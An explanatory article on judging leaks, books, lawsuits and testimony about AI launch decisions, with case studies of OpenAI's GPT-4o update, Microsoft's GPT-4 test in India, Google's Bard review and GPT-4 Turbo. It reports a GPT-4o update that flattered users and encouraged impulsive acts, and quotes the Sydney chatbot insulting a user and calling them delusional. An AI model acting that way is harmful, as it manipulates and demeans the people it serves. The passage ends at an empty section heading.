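# Reliability of leaks, books, lawsuits and whistleblower accounts about AI launch decisions

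## What the sources are and how to test them

AI companies decide several times a year whether to release a new model or feature, try it on some of their users, or hold it back. Outsiders see little of how they make these decisions. What the public knows comes from journalists with sources inside the companies, books, court papers, former employees who speak up, and the companies' own statements. In many of these accounts, the accusation is that a company, most often ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, went ahead with a release despite warnings from its own staff. To judge that accusation, a reader needs to know how a release should work, what the accuser saw, and what the accuser stood to lose.

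### How a frontier model gets released

A "frontier model" is a model at or near the limit of what AI can do. Before releasing one, a company measures its abilities and does "red teaming", which means having people attack the model to see how it fails. Outsiders do some of this work. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies, and the independent testing groups METR and Apollo.

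The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's written policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding whether to release them. The first version took effect on 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, so OpenAI cannot have broken it with earlier releases such as GPT-4. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It counts a harm as severe only if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

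Under that version, staff run automated tests on the model and write up the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel judges whether the model has crossed a threshold called High or a more serious one called Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Staff then describe the safeguards in a separate report, and the panel recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. OpenAI says the panel cannot "filibuster", because leadership may decide without the panel.

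The board can reverse the decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can also delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update for that year's AI summit in Paris. In decisions on safety and security, directors may consider only the company's mission. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important concession that the attorneys general of California and Delaware won when they let OpenAI restructure.

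So a chief executive who rejects the panel's advice overrides a warning and breaks no rule. Many accusations run these two things together.

Frontier models that Microsoft also uses go through another review before release, by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, which have been partners since 2019. In a policy paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said the two companies had agreed on capability levels that trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before its later use in a product. Teams document the risks they found and what they did about them. The companies set up the process in 2021 and used it for GPT-4. Microsoft then runs its own safety review of the finished product. Because one model can face several reviews, a source who says that a launch "skipped safety review" needs to say which one.

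Since 2026, regulators have also had a specific document to ask for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's duties under Californian and EU law, commits it to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable.

### Five questions inside one accusation

The statement "The lab ignored internal warnings" contains at least five claims, and the evidence for each can differ. Together, these claims make up the five-part test.

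1. Did someone give a warning? A warning names a harm or asks for a delay. General unease is weaker, and a complaint made only after the launch is not a warning at all.
2. Did it reach the decision-maker? At OpenAI that is the chief executive or a delegate. A message to a team lead may have stopped there.
3. Did the decision-maker override it? Going ahead after fixing the problem is something else.
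4. Did the company break a rule? The rule may be a law, a contract or the company's own policy, as it stood on the day.
5. Was the warning right? The harm has to have come about, and it has to be the harm that the warning named.

In an invented case, an engineer told a newspaper that a company had released a voice-cloning tool over the objections of its safety staff. Two weeks before launch, the engineer had written a memo warning that strangers could use the tool to imitate anyone from a ten-second clip, and a surviving copy proves the warning was given. But the memo went to a product manager, who added a step asking for the speaker's consent and told nobody higher up. The chief executive approved the launch without hearing of the memo. When the tool went live, the engineer assumed the chief executive had read the memo and dismissed it, and told the newspaper so in good faith. No policy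 required the manager to pass the memo on. A month later, fraudsters cloned voices anyway by faking the consent.

The engineer was right that there was a warning and right about the harm, but wrong that the chief executive, who never received the warning, overrode it. If the company replies that its leadership never overruled the safety staff, that is also true, and a reader who sees only the article and the denial will conclude that somebody is lying.

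In real cases the question about rules is often the hardest, because the companies write the rules and leave themselves room to interpret them. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the second version was better organised than the first but said so little about how sure OpenAI must be of its safeguards that it "isn't much of a commitment". Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a model that reaches Critical for cyberattacks until it has specified safeguards to match. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached that level. By 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models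 for two weeks. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold and kept many other tasks suspended. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that the model was Critical. Two days later it released Astra with stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Whether this amounted to the required halt depends on what counts as development and when the safeguards became good enough, and OpenAI's own leaders decide both.

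### What each kind of source risks

Sources differ in what happens to them if they are wrong.

| Source | What it is | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous journalism | A reporter relays people whom the outlet does not name | For the outlet, a libel suit and its reputation. For the unnamed person, almost nothing, although exposure could cost them their job |
| Book | An author's history, usually built on interviews | Libel and reputation, for author and publisher |
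| Complaint | The document that opens a lawsuit; it states allegations, not findings | Very little. US law generally shields court filings from libel claims |
| Deposition | Sworn questioning of a witness before trial, recorded and open to use in court | Prosecution for perjury, if the witness lied knowingly |
| Open letter | A public statement by a group of employees or experts, often signed | Reputation and future work |
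| Testimony to legislators | A witness's answers or written statement to a parliament or committee | Prosecution for a knowing lie, which in the US Congress can be a crime even without an oath |
| Company statement | A blog post, press comment or safety report | Reputation and, if the public can buy the company's shares, suits by investors |

Some AI companies have had departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements, which bar them from criticising the company. Former employees who have signed one risk a lawsuit or the loss of shares even if their account is accurate.

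Perjury law punishes deliberate lies, so a witness who misremembers a meeting in good faith does not commit perjury by swearing to it. The oath also covers only what the witness claims to know. If an executive testifies that a colleague said the safety board had approved a model, that is good evidence that the colleague said so but much weaker evidence that the board approved it.

A first-hand account comes from someone who saw, did or heard the thing reported; a second-hand account repeats what someone else said they saw, did or heard. The invented engineer gave a first-hand account of writing the memo but had no direct knowledge of what the chief executive read. Inside AI companies, the two kinds of account are easy to confuse. Under the Preparedness Framework, any OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory panel's recommendation, so a person can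 sincerely describe a review they know only from a summary. The best check on either kind of account is a contemporaneous document, meaning a message, memo or record made at the time of the events, because nobody can have adjusted it to fit what happened later.

### How accounts go wrong

A second article on the same story may not provide independent corroboration, which is support from a source that does not draw on the first. In circular reporting, several publications or filings look separate but rest on one original source. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had spread the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, across other teams. The technology site TNW also ran the story, in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but acknowledged that it was relying on the Financial Times, so the two articles count as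 one report. The same thing happens, less visibly, when a plaintiff's lawyers copy a newspaper's claim into a complaint and other newspapers then cite the complaint.

Public accounts of AI launch decisions are subject to selection effects, because some events and people are more likely to be heard about than others. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026. The launches that have become public controversies across the whole industry are a tiny fraction of that number, which covers only one company in one year. Staff who win an argument have little reason to call a reporter. When the tests on Astra led OpenAI to slow its own training, the public learned of it from OpenAI, which had an incentive to publicise a warning it had heeded. Leaks over-represent warnings that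 failed, and company posts over-represent warnings that worked, so neither shows how often warnings are heeded. Non-disparagement agreements further distort the sample by keeping some of the best-placed witnesses quiet.

Motive is the easiest distortion to spot, but also the easiest to overrate. A former employee may have a grievance, a new job at a competitor, or shares that lose value if the story spreads. A rival that sues may want to slow the defendant down as well as win the case. Elon Musk, who sued OpenAI, owns a competing AI developer. News publishers also have financial interests that could bias them for or against AI companies. The Financial Times licenses its journalism to OpenAI, while The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. Neither fact makes a story false, and the licence did not stop the Financial Times from publishing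 its unwelcome report on OpenAI's Preparedness team.

Companies also have a motive when they deny a report, so their denials are worth reading closely. OpenAI responded to the Financial Times report by saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". Its spokesperson added that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. That is hard to distinguish from the arrangement the newspaper had described, so OpenAI was disputing the word "disbanded" rather than the arrangement itself.

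Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to see it as more foreseeable than it was. Psychologists have produced it in many experiments, and honest people show it too. A tester who had ten worries before a launch will remember best the one that came true, and so will the colleagues the tester mentioned it to. The bias affects interviews given years later the most.

### Why an admission outweighs a denial

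Innocent companies deny accusations, and guilty ones usually do too, so a denial is only weak evidence that an accusation is false. As a made-up example, suppose a company would deny a true accusation 90% of the time and a false one 99.9% of the time, and would otherwise admit to it. A reader who thought the accusation was 50% likely to be true should lower that to about 47% after a denial, but raise it to 99% after an admission.

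A real example is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. By 27 April the company could see the problem, and the next day it began to restore the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that "we fell short" and listed repairs. A longer statement, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and described how the company had decided to release the update.

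Training was part of the cause. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that held flattery in check. The review before launch produced mixed evidence. Automated tests looked good, and people in a small user trial seemed to like the new version, but some of the in-house experts who talk to each model before release said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that it had to choose between holding the update back because of these impressions and launching it because of the test and trial results. It launched the update, and wrote that "this was the wrong call". The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest failure was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the experts.

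OpenAI volunteered this account. The most trustworthy part is the disclosure of the experts' doubts, because few outsiders could have known about them and revealing them made the company look worse. A mistake is easier to excuse if nobody noticed it than if someone partly noticed it. Admitting the flattery did OpenAI little harm, since anyone using ChatGPT could already see it.

Even so, it supports a weaker claim than "OpenAI ignored its safety testers". The experts' warning was vague. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and by OpenAI's account none of them explicitly flagged flattery. Their doubts did reach whoever made the decision, who overrode them. OpenAI broke none of the rules it described. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with harm by malicious users, and the release process had no test for flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for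 some time. OpenAI promised only afterwards to let problems of behaviour and personality block a launch. The experts had correctly sensed that something was wrong, but did not say what. OpenAI later wrote that, "looking back", their impressions had been "hinting at something important", but that judgement may partly reflect hindsight.

The company also controlled how the story was told. It called the experts' doubts "subjective flags", wrote "we" instead of naming the person who decided, and paraphrased the experts instead of publishing their notes. An admission is strong evidence for the facts that embarrass the company, but the softer descriptions around those facts come from the same interested party as a denial would.

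## GPT-4 in Bing in India, 2022: denied, then confirmed

OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update itself within about a week, but the facts of an earlier launch decision took far longer to come out. In 2022, before GPT-4 became public in March 2023, Microsoft tested the model on Bing users in India. The Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review such models first, had not cleared it. When a former OpenAI employee raised the matter in 2024, Microsoft denied that the tests had involved GPT-4, but it has since confirmed that they did.

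### A complaint on a support forum

The first sign of trouble is a public post from 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, in which a user called Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot named Sydney. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reproduced parts of the exchange. By Gupta's account, Sydney turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the bot answered that no one would listen, and added: "You are irrelevant and doomed." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it replied that Gupta was either delusional or paranoid. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, according to Semafor. The customer service representative did not understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing.

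Hardly anyone noticed Gupta's post until February 2023, when Microsoft launched a new Bing with a built-in chatbot. Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, published a conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney and declared its love for him. Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data-mapping company Nomic, then found the post and drew attention to it. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote that he first suspected a hoax.

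Fortune could not authenticate the bot's replies, and Microsoft did not comment on them. The best argument that they are real is that they date from November 2022, when the public knew nothing about how Sydney behaved. A hoaxer would have had to invent, by chance, the same behaviour that Roose and others encountered nearly three months later.

Microsoft's first explanations did not hold up well. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran its advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Microsoft had also been testing on real users, and one of them had described the behaviour on the company's forum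 more than two months before the launch. Semafor thought executives could be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts. They had less excuse for being surprised, since Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, within a day in 2016 for posting racist abuse.

A Microsoft spokesperson, Caitlin Roulston, told The Verge that Sydney was the former codename of a chat feature built on "earlier models", and that Microsoft had started testing it in India in late 2020. GPT-4 did not exist then, so the tests must have begun with another model, and the statement was accurate on that point. But it did not identify the model Indian users were talking to two years later. Most readers probably concluded that Indians had used only predecessors of the new Bing, and Microsoft could give that impression without saying anything false.

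Microsoft's paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit later that year has the same gap. It describes many rounds of red teaming before the new Bing's limited preview, as well as the Deployment Safety Board's review of GPT-4. All of this could be true of the February 2023 launch, but the paper does not mention that Microsoft had already given the model to users in India.

### The denial and the reversal

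In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. As an example, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers and a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told The New York Times that, in the view of some colleagues, Microsoft had put a new GPT-4 model into Bing before testing it properly. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), a commentary published the same day, said this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times article and warned that readers looking for "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the Times that the tests in India had not used GPT-4.

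Shaw's denial was wrong, but a careful reader had good reason to believe it that day. Kokotajlo was relaying what unnamed colleagues at OpenAI believed, while Microsoft ran Bing and could look up which model had answered which users. The denial was also much more specific than the phrase "earlier models" had been, and a company has usually checked before making a denial that is so easy to disprove. Shaw may have been passing on bad information from the Bing team, and there is no public evidence that Shaw knew it was false.

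It is less certain when Microsoft reversed its denial than that it did. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), Microsoft confirmed the test after The New Yorker published an investigation on 7 April 2026, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, was condensing a long article into a few paragraphs, and it neither quoted the confirmation nor named the person at Microsoft who gave it. The writer of such a summary can easily mistake an old confirmation for a response to the new article that mentions it, so Microsoft may have confirmed the test well before 2026.

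The date of the correction matters for judging Microsoft. If the company corrected itself soon after the denial, it admitted a mistake, and the New Yorker was repeating an established fact. If it waited until April 2026, it left a false denial uncorrected for 22 months, until reporters returned to the subject with documents. Either way, Microsoft contradicted its own spokesman on a point that embarrassed it, which is much stronger evidence than anything Kokotajlo could offer.

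According to Madhyamam, though, Microsoft confirmed only that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The accusation that the Deployment Safety Board had not cleared the test comes mainly from former OpenAI employees and board members.

### Who knew first-hand

Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, since it described what other employees believed, but it turned out not to be false. Jacob Hilton, another researcher, described the incident in the New Yorker's investigation as "kind of completely ignored". As Madhyamam presents it, his remark is a judgement about how people reacted and gives no detail about what the safety board had approved.

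Tasha McCauley was a director of OpenAI from 2018 until November 2023. According to the New Yorker, Altman did not mention the India test at a board meeting, and McCauley heard about it informally afterwards. McCauley is therefore a first-hand source on what Altman left out, but only a second-hand source on events at Bing. The parts of McCauley's video deposition that Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI contain a broader complaint, that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

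Altman's silence at that meeting is damaging only if he already knew about the test, and Madhyamam's summary does not settle when he found out. According to the summary, OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test, so somebody there knew of the plan, yet OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the deployment at the time. These statements are hard to reconcile, but both could be true if OpenAI staff objected to a proposal and Microsoft went ahead without telling OpenAI's leadership. In that case Altman may have had nothing to report when the board met. If he had learned of the test before the meeting, keeping it from the directors was a serious omission.

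Another reason for caution about OpenAI's supposed advice is that it closely resembles a warning reported earlier. In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft of the risks of building a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing, a story retold in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. That warning concerned the product Microsoft launched to the public in February 2023. OpenAI may have objected on both occasions, or people recalling these events years later may have moved the warning about the public launch back to the Indian test. A message from 2022 would be needed to tell the two claims apart.

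Rosie Campbell's evidence carries more weight because she gave it under oath, in May 2026, as a witness called by Musk's lawyers. She was at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and worked on AI safety. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports her saying that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She gave this as an example of OpenAI's turn from research towards products, but it does not fit that argument well, because Microsoft skipped the review. Campbell was at OpenAI during the test, but the reports of her testimony do not say that she sat on the safety board or handled its paperwork, so she may have learned about the lapse from colleagues, as Kokotajlo did.

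According to TechCrunch, Campbell also testified that the model itself posed no great risk and that she was concerned about the precedent. If a company skips a review of a fairly harmless model and nothing happens, it will find the next review easier to skip, and the next model may be more dangerous. Her claim is easier to believe because it is modest and her side would have gained from a more alarming one. But she was speaking in 2026, when hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4 or its successors and everyone knew roughly what it could do. The safety board did not know that in 2022, and the review was meant to find out, so hindsight may have made the risk look smaller to her.

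OpenAI's 2024 reply to the open letter did not address India. A spokeswoman told the Times that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and would keep talking to governments and others. OpenAI had less to lose from the India story than Microsoft did, and it could have said whether the safety board had approved the test, but the statement Platformer quoted neither confirmed nor denied this.

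### The features Altman said were approved

Readers easily confuse the India test with an accusation against Altman from the same winter, involving the same safety board. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. In the fuller version of the story, she found this out by asking for the documents.

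Toner would know both parts of this, because she heard Altman's assurance as a director and then checked it. She also has an obvious motive, since she was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 and she lost her seat when he returned. In May 2024, she made a more general accusation on a podcast, that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes (Fortune, 2024). The podcast and Hagey's book can't be counted as two confirmations, because Toner may be the source of both. The documents themselves would provide independent corroboration by showing what the safety board had approved and when.

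Even with those documents, the meaning of "not approved" would matter, because the safety board may have rejected two of the features or may not have reviewed them yet. Altman may have misled the directors deliberately or repeated a staff member's mistake. The claim as reported supports the conclusion that the directors received false information about a safety review, but it does not show that OpenAI released two features against the safety board's advice.

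Members of the board that took over after Altman's return answered Toner by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that his dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. They added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company. None of this bears on the three features, because the old board could have dismissed Altman for lack of candour without concerns about any particular product, and he could have been open with the new directors in 2024 after misinforming the old ones in 2022.

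### Verdict on the India test

It is uncertain whether anyone gave a warning before the test. The only evidence is the second-hand report that OpenAI advised against it. Gupta complained when the test was already running, so the complaint could have served as a warning only about the public launch that followed.

The public does not know who at Microsoft approved the test, so it is also unclear whether a warning reached that person. Gupta's complaint appears to have gone no further than a confused customer service representative. If OpenAI's advice did reach the decision-maker, Microsoft overrode it.

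There is good evidence that Microsoft broke a rule requiring the Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. The board's process dated from 2021, so the rule was already in force. Campbell testified that GPT-4 reached Indian users before that review, and Microsoft has admitted to the test itself. The users were members of the public who did not know what they were testing, which is the situation the review is meant to cover, although Microsoft could argue that a limited trial was not a release. The companies had made the rule themselves, and there is no sign that anyone faced a penalty for breaking it.

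There is little evidence that a warning proved right. The only known harm was a chatbot's rudeness, and no one has shown that the Sydney that insulted Gupta ran on GPT-4 rather than on one of the "earlier models". Microsoft skipped a review it had promised, but the evidence that it ignored a danger is much weaker. Campbell, the only witness known to have addressed the question under oath, did not think the danger was great.

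## Google's Bard, 2023: one risk review, two readings

Both sides of the dispute over Google's chatbot Bard accept most of the facts but disagree about what they mean, whereas the dispute over the Bing test in India was about facts, such as which model users there were talking to. In March 2023 two staff reviewers concluded that Bard was not ready for release. Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation group they worked in, changed their assessment. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March.

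### The reports of April 2023

The New York Times published the story first, in early April, and Communications Today reprinted it as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. The reporters drew on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of the two companies, but for the Bard review they cited only two unnamed "people familiar with the process". According to these people, the reviewers believed that Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements despite its safeguards and recommended blocking the release, but Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. "Familiar with the process" could describe the reviewers or colleagues who heard about the dispute afterwards, so a reader cannot tell whether this is a first-hand account.

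The Times had better evidence of pressure from the top. Its reporters reviewed a recording in which Gennai told her staff about a meeting held after ChatGPT came out, where Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, spoke to the executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council. Gennai recalled that Walker told them AI was "the company priority", asked for their concerns and added, "Let's get in line." Some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards, she said. Gennai had attended the meeting and was talking to her own team, not to a reporter. The recording does not cover what happened to the Bard review months later.

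About two weeks after the Times article, Bloomberg published a longer one, which Insurance Journal (2023) reprinted as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*. It drew on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents, including screenshots of staff discussions. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that Gennai had "overruled" the reviewers' evaluation. They may be the same people who had spoken to the Times, so the second article does not necessarily corroborate the first independently. Bloomberg also quoted several former Google employees by name, but none is known to have taken part in the review. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in February 2021, and Gaurav Nemade had worked on Google's chatbots only until 2020. Gennai is the only named person with direct knowledge of the review.

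Bloomberg also described a December 2022 meeting at which Gennai prepared her group for compromises. Google scored its products in several categories before release. Gennai said child safety still had to score 100%, but 80 or 85 might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Employees said managers had told safety staff not to try to kill any of the generative AI tools in development.

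The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported in January, before Bard was announced, that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of potential harms. Hindsight cannot have shaped this evidence of pressure, but the newspaper took the detail from an earlier Times report, so this evidence also comes from the Times.

### Gennai's two answers

Gennai told the Times by email that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided to go ahead with a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger guardrails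 and disclaimers. Google told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates.

In the two quoted replies, Gennai did not deny removing the recommendation to block the release. Her explanation that reviewers should not have made one sounds like a reason for removing it. The removal is therefore fairly safe to believe, although the original evidence for it came from two anonymous people. It is harder to say whether she played down the risks. Her account and theirs could both be true, because a document can list more risks than before and rate each as less serious.

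Bloomberg's word "overruled" doesn't fit well with the account in the Times, because overruling a recommendation means hearing it and deciding against it. According to Gennai, the senior leaders made the decision. If the analysis they received no longer contained the recommendation, they may not have known that the reviewers wanted to stop the launch. The warning would then have stopped one level below the people who could act on it, much as the invented engineer's memo stopped with a product manager. The leaders would have approved Bard based on an incomplete document, which is arguably a worse failure than ignoring a complete one. They could hardly have missed the general unhappiness among staff, but this was not a formal finding from the reviewers.

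### Whether "experiment" answered the concerns

The timing casts doubt on Google's claim that it made Bard an experiment because of the debates. *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* (Elias, 2023), a CNBC report based on audio of a company meeting on 2 March, quotes chief executive Sundar Pichai telling staff that when Google launched Bard, "we'll make clear it's an experimental product". The reviewers submitted their evaluation sometime in March, so the label probably came first and is unlikely to have been a concession to that evaluation. It may have been a response to earlier arguments. Bloomberg's sources said instead that leaders had decided the public might forgive the shortcomings of products called experiments.

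But the early date also helps Gennai. If Bard was already an experiment when the reviewers started work, she may have told them from the outset to list risks and leave the launch decision to others. Google's published rules make that look unusual. According to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), reviewers "provide launch guidance", which could mean approval, approval with recommendations or "more holistic rework". They also had to consider the harm of not launching, which is hard to do without forming a view on whether to launch. Google attributed its decision not to release Imagen, an image generator, to concerns about stereotypes and bias. But the possible outcomes did not include an outright block, and Google wrote that reviewers approved most launches if teams applied their suggestions. Google did review experiments, including a site where outsiders could try early applications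 of its LaMDA model, but the document has no separate rule for them, so it does not establish what Google had asked the Bard reviewers to do.

Google's limits on Bard only partly addressed the reviewers' worry. At first only people in the US and the UK could sign up, according to Pichai's memo to staff on the day of the release, which Newsio (2023) reposted. Google also capped the number of exchanges in a conversation. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) lists further measures, including a notice telling users to double-check answers, a warning not to rely on Bard for medical or legal advice and a button for checking a response through Google Search. Restricting access reduces the number of people who can be harmed, and a notice may make users more careful, but neither makes false answers less frequent. By December 2023 Bard was available in more than 170 countries and territories.

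If the Times's sources were right, the reviewers had also considered safeguards and still thought Bard wasn't ready. Google's list of safeguards is therefore an answer to them only if Google added some of those safeguards after their review. The 2023 report gives some support for this. Google wrote there that recommendations from its risk assessment led to extra adversarial testing and more "dogfooding" (trial use by its own staff) before the first release. If that was the March assessment, Google had less than three weeks for this work. The report does not mention that anyone advised against the release.

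### What would decide between the readings

Comparing both versions of the document would settle most of the dispute, because it would show whether Gennai corrected errors or removed findings, and whether the severity ratings went down. The analysis sent to the senior leaders and any record of their discussion matter as much, because they would show whether the leaders knew about the recommendation. Any written instructions given to the reviewers before March would test Gennai's claim about their role. The reviewers could also say whether they agreed to the changes, which matters because adding risks that a colleague missed, with their consent, is quite different from rewriting their finding without their knowledge.

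As of December 2026, none of this appears to have become public, and neither reviewer appears to have given an account under their own name. The US Justice Department filed Elias's article as an exhibit in its case over Google's dominance of search, but the article does not mention the review. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that Gennai had left as leader of the Responsible Innovation group and that Google had moved 90% of the group's staff to the trust and safety team. Gennai is now a consultant on responsible AI, according to GetPodcast.

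### The harshest messages from a very large test

Most readers probably remember the Bard story for the staff remarks that Bloomberg quoted from the screenshots. One worker called Bard "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". A third wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would end in a crash. A fourth said its answers on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February, an employee posted a note reading, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

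Pichai's memo put the number of employees who helped test Bard at 80,000. Bloomberg quoted five. If each of the 80,000 had asked only ten questions and one answer in 50,000 was dangerous, they would have seen 16 dangerous answers, more than enough for a newspaper article. A reporter could have quoted the same remarks if one answer in 50 had been dangerous. The remarks therefore show that Bard could fail badly, but they are almost useless for estimating how often it did. This selection effect would exist even if every remark was accurate and every reporter honest.

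The test was also designed to find faults. Pichai had asked staff to spend two to four hours to "pressure test Bard", according to CMSWire, and company leaders wanted them to rewrite its wrong answers. Some testers were also angry about layoffs. Google and its parent company had cut about 12,000 jobs in January, and *Leaked messages show Googlers are taking out their frustrations over layoffs* (Maxwell and Langley, 2023) reported that employees complained about the request coming on top of the stress of those cuts. One internal meme, quoted by Android Authority, called both the Bard launch and the layoffs "rushed, botched, and myopic". Anger may explain the tone of a message, and perhaps why someone posted it, but it does not explain Bard's wrong answer about landing a plane.

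A fair sample would be drawn at random from ordinary use, because even a random sample of the staff test would include too many attempts to break the chatbot. Raters would score Bard's answers alongside ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, without knowing which system had produced each one. The comparison matters because some Google employees told Bloomberg that Bard was safer than its competitors, a view the article covered in one sentence without quoting anyone. If raters read 3,000 randomly chosen Bard answers and found none dangerous, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. That would still allow up to 800 dangerous answers among 800,000.

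In its 2023 report, Google described how its teams put large sets of hostile and sensitive questions to Bard, measured how often it gave an unsafe response and checked that the rate met launch goals. Google published neither the rates nor the goals. The description accompanies the December 2023 version of Bard, so Google may not have measured the March version as thoroughly.

The reviewers' evaluation is much less subject to this selection effect than the messages are, because assessing Bard was the reviewers' job and they would have had to submit something whether or not they liked the product. Two reviewers who recommend blocking a product are therefore better evidence that it was unready than five alarming remarks from a pool of 80,000, although the remarks got most of the attention.

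### Verdict on Bard

The reviewers clearly warned of inaccurate and dangerous statements, and by the Times's account they asked Google to block the release. In her replies, Gennai confirmed that an evaluation existed and that she had changed it.

Gennai received the warning. By her account, senior leaders made the decision. Whether they received the warning too depends on how much of it remained in the analysis she sent them, which nobody outside Google has seen.

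Google went ahead against the reviewers' advice, but it is unclear whether anyone with the power to stop the launch knowingly overrode them. Google limited the release and may have added safeguards in response to the review, but none of the measures it has described would have removed the reviewers' main objection by 21 March.

There is no good evidence that Google broke a rule. Its reviewers gave guidance and had no published veto power, and two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary. Google seems to have lowered some of its own standards before launching Bard, which it was free to do.

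The warning was right about inaccuracy, and Google conceded this by telling users to double-check Bard's answers. There is less evidence that Bard was dangerous. About two weeks after the release, Callum Hood, head of research at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, told Fortune (2023) that the group's tests had shown how easily people could get around Bard's safety features. Those testers were trying to make Bard produce misinformation, which is a different problem from Bard misleading someone who asks an innocent question. Neither the Times nor Bloomberg reported that anyone had been harmed by following Bard's advice, although both were writing within a month of the launch.

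## GPT-4 Turbo, 2023: a claim about the safety board traced to its source

The Bard dispute is hard to settle because neither reviewer appears to have spoken under their own name. The story about GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023, is easier to test because two of the people who passed it on have testified under oath. According to the story, Sam Altman wrongly told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had excused the model from review by the Deployment Safety Board. In at least one retelling, OpenAI then released the model without a review. Murati says she made sure it had one.

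### How the story travelled

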